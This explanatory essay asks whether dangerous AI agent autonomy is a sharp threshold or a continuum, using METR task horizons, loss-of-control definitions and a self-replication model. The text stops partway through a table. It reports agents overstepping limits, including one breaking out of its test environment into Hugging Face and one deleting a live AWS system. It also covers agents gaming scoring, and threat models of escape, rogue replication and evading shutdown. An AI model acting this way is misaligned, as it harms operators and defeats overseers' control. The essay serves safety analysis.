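# Is dangerous AI autonomy a bright-line threshold or a continuum of rising risk?

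## What do the two views claim?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which takes many steps without a person directing each one. For example, a model that opens a company's code, runs it, finds a fault, repairs it and puts the repaired version on the company's servers is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the fault is not. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to. Companies began deploying agents in large numbers in 2025, and agents have since completed increasingly long tasks.

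Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how the danger changes as AI agents become more autonomous. On the threshold view, agents above some level of autonomy are different in kind and far more dangerous than those below it. On the continuum view, risk rises gradually with capability and depends on how people deploy agents, so no single level separates safe from dangerous. The disagreement matters in practice because a developer or regulator who wants to limit agents has to decide whether to set a threshold and, if so, where.

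### What a task horizon measures

The best-known measure of autonomy is the task horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled programmer two hours. METR calculates the horizon from expert times and agent results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

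A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. In the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that it is not, as the name may suggest, the time for which an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row still count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. The human in the comparison is also new to the work, closer to a freelance contractor on the first day than to an employee who knows the project.

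The 50% success rate reflects both luck on each attempt and real gaps in what the agent can do. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

At the start of 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a little under five hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the best agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon measures only one kind of ability. Its definition doesn't include getting money, copying software to new machines or resisting a shutdown, so anyone who wants to infer a level of danger from it has to justify that link separately.

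### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes loss of control as when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous systems. Others take seriously the possibility of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

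Such a loss of control would require three things together. First, the system must be capable of hiding its actions from overseers, carrying out plans in complicated surroundings and defeating attempts to regain control. Second, it must have a propensity to use those abilities in ways that undermine control. Somebody might instruct it to do so, or training might leave it with goals that conflict with what its developers intended. Propensity does not require malice. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, to get a good result on a cybersecurity test. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to finish its task.

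The remaining condition is a setting that allows the harm. Bengio and colleagues break it down into the importance of the systems an agent can access, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

If a loss of control needs all of these, no level of capability is sufficient by itself, which seems to favour the continuum view. But Bengio and colleagues describe the dangerous setting as one in which systems "have or can gain" access. A sufficiently able agent might obtain permissions that its deployer withheld, and then the setting would no longer be an independent safeguard. The disagreement between the two views therefore depends partly on how far capability can substitute for access.

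Other writers use "loss of control" much more broadly. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), it begins as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model that could work for very long periods took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, strengthened its safeguards and later restored limited access. This episode counts as loss of control under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, because OpenAI could still stop the model.

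Some of the disagreement over thresholds is therefore about definitions. Defining loss of control by whether people can regain it creates a dividing line, while defining it by how well developers can predict a system makes it a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes the idea of degrees further, arguing that people can lose varying amounts of control to AI far below superintelligence and that such situations have existed for a long time. Both definitions are legitimate, but neither can settle whether severe and lasting loss of control arrives suddenly. The narrower definition, based on whether people can regain control, is more useful for studying that question.

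### The case for a threshold

The threshold view requires only that mistakes stop being correctable at some point, even if AI abilities grow gradually. When an agent does damage today, someone withdraws its access, works out what went wrong and repairs the system. This is possible because people control something the agent depends on, such as its computers, its electricity or the money that pays for both. If an agent no longer depended on people for these things, they would lose this remedy for every fault at once, including faults that had been minor until then.

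Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this kind of argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide history into a Before, in which people can observe their failures, and an After, in which AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. They compare the approach to the After to climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings a greater reward, but nobody can see the top, and the top rung explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes this image and rejects it because experience with AI so far does not suggest such a world. That experience is weak evidence against the ladder, because the lower rungs would be safe whether or not the top one explodes. For the same reason, it is not evidence for the ladder either, so the book's case has to rest on some mechanism that would make the last rung different.

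In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher now at METR, proposes a more concrete milestone: an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. She told the magazine Asterisk, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, that AI systems seem to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity completely extinct. But she also calls it a late milestone, and expects weaker ones to matter more directly for policy. So Cotra supports the idea that a consequential line exists, but doubts that policymakers should focus on it.

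A self-sustaining agent is one such weaker case. It could obtain the money and computing power to keep running, and to run more copies of itself, without human help, but it would still depend on power stations and chip factories that people operate. Much of the argument about thresholds concerns this nearer milestone, which is easy to confuse with the stronger case.

### The case for a continuum

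Someone who holds the continuum view can grant that an unstoppable agent would be worse than a stoppable one, but still claim that there is no single step along the way at which to draw the line, because abilities improve unevenly and combine. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues against thresholds that treat each ability separately, since moderate levels of two abilities may be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. For example, an agent that is mediocre at both hacking and deceiving people might stay below the threshold for each, yet get past a guard who would have stopped a specialist in either.

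Danger also varies widely at a fixed level of ability. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe two ways of losing control. In one, an agent escapes its original environment and acquires resources on its own. In June 2026 they judged that this required abilities that systems had not fully demonstrated. In the other, an agent that an institution has legitimately installed goes beyond its intended limits while the people around it check less and less. This requires no new abilities. Their example is an Amazon Web Services coding agent that received a routine bug to fix in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. An outage is far less serious than permanent loss of control, but this one shows how much harm an agent can do through its permissions alone, and a horizon measured in a laboratory would have given no warning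 of it.

Among AI companies, OpenAI has stated a continuum view most plainly. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive as a sudden jump. It now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI reasons that developers who expect a sudden jump should treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as it did when it initially held back its early model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, they make the next system safe by learning from the present one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

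The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, asked in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* what "continuous" is supposed to mean. OpenAI's account describes how quickly systems become more useful, but a series of small improvements can still include one after which failures are no longer survivable. Learning from the current system works well as long as someone survives the next failure and can learn from it.

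### Danger, measurement and rules

People debating this subject tend to answer one of three questions and assume they have answered the others. The first is whether the actual danger jumps at some level of autonomy. The second is whether anyone can measure where that level is and whether a given agent has reached it. The third is whether rules should specify a level.

A sharp rule can be a good response to a risk that rises smoothly. A car doing 51 kilometres an hour is barely more dangerous than one doing 49, but a town may reasonably set the speed limit at 50 because drivers can read the sign, a camera can check their speed, and a court does not have to weigh the merits of each journey. Continuous risk is therefore not by itself an objection to writing a number into a policy. A critic would have to argue that the number is poorly chosen, that drivers can easily get around it, or that the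 speeds the camera records have little to do with crashes.

Thin ice is the opposite case, because it has a sharp threshold that nobody can see. The ice either holds a walker or breaks, but a person on the shore can't tell where it will break, and each safe step feels much like the last. A sensible rule would keep people well back from the likely breaking point, or off the lake until someone has drilled to check the thickness. Both rules deliberately set their limit somewhere other than where the ice gives way.

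The measurement problem is already severe for AI agents. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Tests with few very long tasks do not distinguish well between strong agents. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added more tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), still reported that measuring such abilities was becoming more difficult.

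Finding the level at which ability becomes dangerous is a separate problem from measuring how able an agent is, and probably a harder one. Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to assess at what point models would be likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory safeguards. They add that even with agreed thresholds, it would be hard to tell when a model had crossed them. A dangerous level could still exist, but these difficulties are a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that it is, say, a horizon of one month.

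Risk that builds gradually can also end in an abrupt loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes an account of "accumulative" loss of control, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until a trigger point, when control is lost. Either the continuum or the threshold view could seem right to someone who saw only part of this process.

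### The forms a limit can take

AI policies draw several distinct kinds of line. One is the capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator must act. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 contains one for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI automation. Ability is a stand-in for risk, which also depends on the AI's propensities and its setting, so crossing a capability threshold does not establish that harm is likely.

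An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards or a halt will follow. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses this structure, setting two thresholds for AI that carries out AI research and recommending a set of measures for each. Such a commitment is weak if the response is vague, even when the condition is clear, and a strict response may never be triggered if nobody can tell when the condition is met.

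A red line is a limit that must not be crossed whatever the benefit. It may forbid a behaviour, a capability or a use. For example, "No agent may copy itself to computers outside its operator's control" would be a red line on behaviour. It would apply equally to weak and strong agents, so people can support it whether or not they think danger jumps at some task horizon. But it would only work if someone could detect the copying. The *Singapore Consensus* of July 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, still lists defining clear red lines that people can apply in practice as a research priority for loss of control.

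## Does the task horizon contain a natural danger line?

If danger jumps at some level of autonomy, the task horizon is an obvious place to look for the jump, because it measures weak and strong agents on one scale, in units anyone can understand. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a similar scale in 2023, before METR's measurements. He suggested calling a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it outperforms most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-month AGI, for example, would outperform most experts given a month on most cognitive tasks. Ngo's scale treats AGI as a matter of degree, and no value of t is special. METR's horizon is also a continuous scale with no special value, though it covers a far narrower range of tasks.

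A natural danger line would be a task horizon at which something changes, not a round number that someone chose. It could follow from the mathematics of long tasks or appear as a kink in the measurements.

### How METR estimates a horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. The length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one slow worker than an ordinary average would. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours rather than two and a half. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that there were usually about four attempts per task, and that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no usable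 timing, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

METR next turns a model into an agent by connecting it to tools and adjusts the setup using a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each real task, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Writing p for the chance of success and t for the human time, METR assumes that

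log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, a is higher for stronger agents, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right side equals zero, since the odds are then even.

This formula, a logistic curve, is smooth whatever the data look like. Even if agents could do every task up to three hours long and none beyond that, the fitted curve would show a steep slope instead of a cliff. So the curve lacks a cliff partly because of the formula METR chose. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary that doesn't explain how an agent's reasoning breaks down.

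### One agent has many horizons

METR also chose the 50% success rate. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. The improvement over OpenAI's earlier model o3 also depended on the success rate. GPT-5's horizon was about 50% longer at the lower rate and 25% longer at the higher one.

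Those two figures determine GPT-5's whole curve. The odds of success fall from four to one for 25-minute tasks to even for 137-minute tasks. That is about two and a half doublings in length, so each doubling cuts the odds by a little over 40%. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. But people running a nuclear plant or a bank would care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

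The 80% figure is less reliable than it looks. METR cautions that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. Getting better at very long tasks therefore flattens the entire curve, which can shorten an agent's 80% horizon. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) thinks the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

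Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested a simple model of why longer tasks are harder. It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with length again measured in human time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h). The chance halves each time the task gets longer by h, as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life.

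On Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, has an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 13 hours and a 6% chance of finishing a 160-hour project, about a month's work. If people insisted on 99% reliability, they could leave this agent that can "do a week of work" alone only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

GPT-5 fits Ord's constant-hazard model only roughly. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. For a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the model gives a 6% chance of success, while METR's fitted curve for GPT-5 gives 24%. So by METR's curve, GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on long ones than a constant hazard would imply.

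A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ enormously in how hard they are for an AI. That would explain why GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks near its horizon, a pattern Nguyen and Fithian also found across 26 AI systems. If every run were an independent draw from METR's curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. The hazard could still be constant within each task but far higher in some tasks than in others, in which case averaging over all the tasks would give a flatter curve than Ord's formula. On the Project Euler puzzles, exponential decay and METR's logistic curve ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons, so those data don't favour either.

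It matters little here whether Ord's model or METR's curve is right, because neither contains a natural danger line. In Ord's model, an agent is as likely to fail in the next hour as in the last one, however long it has been working, so no task length is a natural place to draw the line.

### Could error repair create a threshold?

Both formulas describe results but don't model what happens when an agent makes a mistake and notices it. The best mathematical case for a threshold depends on this process, since a capable programmer makes mistakes constantly and still finishes the task.

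If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is 0.99 to the power n. That chance falls to 50% at about 69 steps. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance falls to 50% at about 693 steps. If it repairs 99 in a hundred, that happens at about 6,900 steps.

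The task horizon is inversely proportional to the share of errors that go unrepaired, so halving that share doubles the horizon, whether the repair rate rises from zero to 50% or from 98% to 99%. An agent that went from repairing no errors to repairing nine in ten would have ten times the horizon without being any better at the individual steps. That could look like a change in kind from outside, but no repair rate below 100% marks a threshold. The horizon grows faster at high repair rates only because each percentage point is a larger fraction of the errors still unrepaired. It becomes infinite only when every error is repaired, which no worker achieves.

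If repairs can also introduce errors, there is a real threshold in the error rate. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes new problems. Suppose each repair takes 20 steps. With a 1% error rate per step, a repair causes 0.2 new errors on average, those cause 0.04 more, and the errors die out after about 1.25 in total, including the first. The threshold is 5%, at which each repair causes one new error on average. Above that rate, errors multiply and the agent falls further behind the longer it works.

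It is a threshold in the ability to finish long work, though, and agents would probably cross it at different times for different kinds of work. An agent gets immediate evidence of a mistake when its program fails its tests, but not when it picks the wrong research question. In an average over hundreds of tasks, these crossings would appear as a period of faster growth rather than a single jump.

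The choice of yardstick can also make the horizon infinite. People, too, fail more often on longer tasks, so instead of fixing the success rate at 50%, one could measure the task length up to which an agent does at least as well as a human. If the agent's success falls off no faster than people's, this human-relative horizon can become astronomically large. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an example in its title. The post doesn't treat the number as a literal forecast, but concludes that METR's trends at fixed reliability probably understate how quickly agents are approaching human performance on long software tasks. An agent whose human-relative horizon has just become infinite may be only slightly better than it was the month before.

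### What the measurements show

The measured horizon has grown fast, and its growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, with no very large jumps along the way. METR's November 2026 update put it at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. One reason may be that AI now helps to build AI, since *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate.

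So the trend has steepened over several years without a visible break. The increase still surprised people who study it professionally. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By November, the best agents had reached a horizon of about a working week.

The past curve is a poor guide to whether a break is coming. METR compared several trend shapes on AI models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. But Moss, using more recent data, found four reasonable statistical models that fitted the past equally well and disagreed strongly about the future. Anyone who says the curve either predicts or rules out an imminent jump is therefore relying on an assumption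 about its shape.

The smooth trend also applies to a particular kind of work, since METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check. For the November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgment. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That fits a little awkwardly with the finding that none of the designs were useful,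 but a design can be nearly good enough and still not be worth running. The improvement looks gradual here too, though this rests on only two points in time.

METR's tests of individual models also show uneven abilities. In June, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model it had previously tested could solve, but made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research task. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

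The data do contain a kink, but at unexpectedly short task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and instead fitted a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere, so a half-hour task in METR's collection is not much harder for an AI than a two-minute one. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have multiplied their horizon by ten. On tasks held back from the fitting, their two models beat the standard method on all twelve measures they tried, mostly because they did better for AI systems of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the methods give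 nearly the same results.

This kink is harmless, and it is the opposite of the one the threshold view needs, because the horizon rose sharply while ability rose slowly. Nguyen and Fithian warn that horizon growth could next speed up or slow down, since nobody has established how much harder tasks of 50 or 500 human hours are for an AI than tasks of five. If they are hardly any harder, a modest improvement in ability could take agents from a day's work to a month's within a release or two. If they are much harder, horizons could stall while ability keeps growing.

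### Smooth on what scale?

Gregory Lewis bases a general objection on this sort of problem in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay that Nguyen and Fithian cite. He argues that "smooth" and "sudden" mean little unless ability has an interval scale, on which equal distances stand for equal amounts. Temperature has such a scale, since warming a litre of water from 10 to 20 degrees takes about as much heat as warming it from 20 to 30. Finishing places in a race don't form one, because the gap between first and second may be a few centimetres or a whole lap. Scores of AI ability seem closer to finishing places. They put the agents in order, but someone can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another without contradicting any observation about which agent beats which.

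How the task horizon appears to grow depends on the scale used to plot it. In hours, it looks nearly flat for years and then rises sharply in 2026. METR usually plots the logarithm, which makes the rise look steady. On Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale, the rise slows in the region where tasks are about equally hard. All three plots are based on the same agents' passes and failures on the same tasks.

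Lewis's objection damages both views, since "ability has risen smoothly, so danger will too" depends on the choice of scale as much as "ability is about to jump" does. The question about thresholds is still meaningful, because the probability of an irreversible loss of control has a natural scale from zero to one, and calendar time has a natural scale too. However anybody measures ability, we can ask whether that probability could go from 1% to 50% within six months, and this is the question that matters to people who have to prepare. But the objection does mean that we can't infer the answer from the shape of a capability chart.

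### How precisely could anyone locate a line?

Suppose a natural line existed anyway, such as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and a company or regulator wanted to know when an agent had reached it.

The first difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number lasting eight hours or longer, but only to 31 (METR, 2026). For many of the longest tasks, the human completion time was also estimated rather than measured, as it was for shorter tasks. This is why METR warns about figures above 16 hours. In June, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

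Technical choices also matter more as agents approach the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its statistical method. Correcting it shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, took account of the fact that METR's figures for how long tasks take people are themselves estimates. Allowing for ordinary uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. The largest effect came from assuming that the times were systematically off by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another. This moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92.

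At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, so a company that had promised to stop at 40 hours might stop about four months too early or too late. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to about 13 months. Choosing 80% reliability instead of 50% changes GPT-5's horizon by the equivalent of nearly nine months of progress.

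The growth rate, by contrast, hardly changed. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that lengthens all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. The growth rate could still be biased if METR happened to use stronger people for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR. Apart from that possible bias, METR's data show how fast agents' horizons are growing much more reliably than how long they are, which makes a limit set at a fixed number of hours harder to enforce.

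### The same agents inside OpenAI and Google

All these errors are small next to the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave more detailed measurements of how agents perform for OpenAI's staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

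In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared such figures with an extrapolation of METR's results. Naam's extrapolation gave the best model of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

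The factors of 133 and 177 are the least fair of Naam's comparisons, because they compare the best model from any company with what OpenAI and Google observed in their own models. When Naam used the same models on both sides, the gap at 80% shrank to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. This largely answers one reply to his essay, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. A factor of 33 is still about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate.

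Another reply is that the 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, into METR-style horizons. METR's older tasks stopped giving reliable answers at 16 hours, so nobody can use them to check the conversion at 26.7 hours.

The reply about impossible tasks is the most damaging of the three. METR makes sure its tasks are well specified, while employees give agents work that may be confused, blocked by a missing permission or beyond anyone's ability. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as GPT-5's, that higher bar alone would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of about five. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. OpenAI's results fit this explanation fairly well. Its agents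 succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. That is a drop by a factor of ten to twenty, compared with three under Ord's model.

The human baselines may also differ. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a 12-minute task could take an hour or more for the newcomers whom METR times. These differences don't eliminate the gap. METR says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The same agent can therefore be far above a 40-hour line on one kind of work and far below it on another.

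Naam takes the internal figures as a reason to expect slower progress towards superintelligence. They are less reassuring about danger, because the relevant horizon depends on the harm in question. An agent trying to break into a computer system has a fairly clear test of success, as METR's tasks do. An agent that had to run a business for a year would face messier work, closer to what OpenAI's staff hand over.

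### How danger can jump when the horizon does not

Danger can rise very abruptly even if the task horizon grows smoothly. Suppose a harmful project would take a human expert 160 hours, and agents can attempt it 100 times. If the attempts are independent, Ord's model gives the following chances of success:

| 50% horizon | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
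| 10 hours | 0.0015% | 0.15% |
| 20 hours | 0.4% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 99.8% |

When the horizon doubles twice, which takes about seven months at the current rate, the project goes from almost hopeless to almost certain to succeed. METR's chart would show this as two ordinary steps along a straight line. The jump comes from combining a long chain of steps with a large number of tries, without any new kind of ability.

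The result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, and the evidence is against it. Agents tend to succeed every time or fail every time at a given task, so the hundredth attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. If the curve is as flat as GPT-5's and repeated attempts don't help at all, the chance of success would rise from about 9% to 16% to 24% over the same seven months. That rise is gradual, but it starts at a much more worrying level. Real projects presumably fall between these extremes, depending on how much agents vary their approach from one attempt to the next, which METR's horizon does not measure.

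Even where the rise is steep, its position depends on the project as much as on the agent. For a 1,600-hour project, the steep part would come at horizons ten times as long. And if a single failed attempt would alert the defenders, the attacker gets only one try and needs reliability more than a long horizon. At 99% reliability, the agent with a 40-hour horizon can handle only 35-minute tasks. A 40-hour horizon may thus be far past the danger point for an attack that anyone can retry quietly and far short of it for one that has to work the first time. The many possible harms differ in how long they take to carry out and how much failure they tolerate, so their separate jumps would be spread out along the scale.

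The horizon record is therefore decent evidence against one version of the threshold view, in which general ability at software tasks jumps suddenly at some task length, because no such jump has appeared at the lengths METR can measure well. It is very weak evidence about a version in which the threshold lies in the consequences of an agent's success. For instance, an agent that has to pay for its own computers either earns more than it spends or eventually stops running, and whether it earns enough depends on prices and competition as well as skill.

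## Would agents that can sustain themselves cross a real threshold?

An agent that earns more than its computers cost, or steals computing power, can start a second copy of itself, and that copy can start others. This copying is probably the strongest mechanism for a real threshold in autonomy, because a population of agents can keep growing if each one starts more than one copy on average before it shuts down, and otherwise it will eventually die out.

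### From one agent to a population

The idea goes back to ARC Evals, now called METR. The group's paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a combination of abilities. An agent must make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use money or other resources to get more computing power. It must install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself. It must also recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another. The definition doesn't require the agent to escape from its developer, because the group wanted the threshold to remain useful after someone leaked or stole a model.

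Kinniment and Sato's group singled out this combination because it makes it much harder to set an upper limit on a system's other abilities. Testing one agent for an afternoon gives little evidence of what it could do with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies".

In 2023, agents were far from being able to do this. The group built four of them, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks, from finding a password on a computer to tricking a consenting student into revealing a university login. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the test on the student, one agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name. The group thought the failed tasks were considerably easier than replicating in the real world, but warned that its tests couldn't rule out that the next generation of models would be able to replicate.

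*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says that METR's 2024 work, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Evading shutdown was not among the four abilities in the 2023 definition. It matters because the number of copies depends on how fast people remove them, as well as on how fast income and computing power allow new ones to appear.

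### The reproduction ratio

The reproduction ratio, R, is the average number of new running copies that one copy starts before someone shuts it down. Epidemiologists use the same quantity to work out whether a disease will spread.

Suppose defenders shut down 10% of running copies each week, while 9% of copies start a new one. R is then 9/10, or 0.9. A few copies may multiply by chance for a while, but the population is certain to die out eventually.

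If 11% of copies replicate each week instead, R is 1.1 and the population can survive. It still may not, because defenders may catch the first copy before it replicates. Let q be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next event in that copy's life is a shutdown with probability 10/21 or a replication with probability 11/21. After a replication there are two copies, and the chance that both lines disappear is q². So

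q = 10/21 + (11/21) × q²

The relevant solution is q = 10/11, so one copy starts a lasting population about 9% of the time. If ten copies begin independently, all ten lines die out with probability (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, so at least one survives about 61% of the time.

This model, a birth-death process, gives the following results for other rates:

| Weekly replication rate | Weekly shutdown rate | R | Average total copies from one founder | Chance that one copy founds a lasting population | Chance that ten copies do |
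|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
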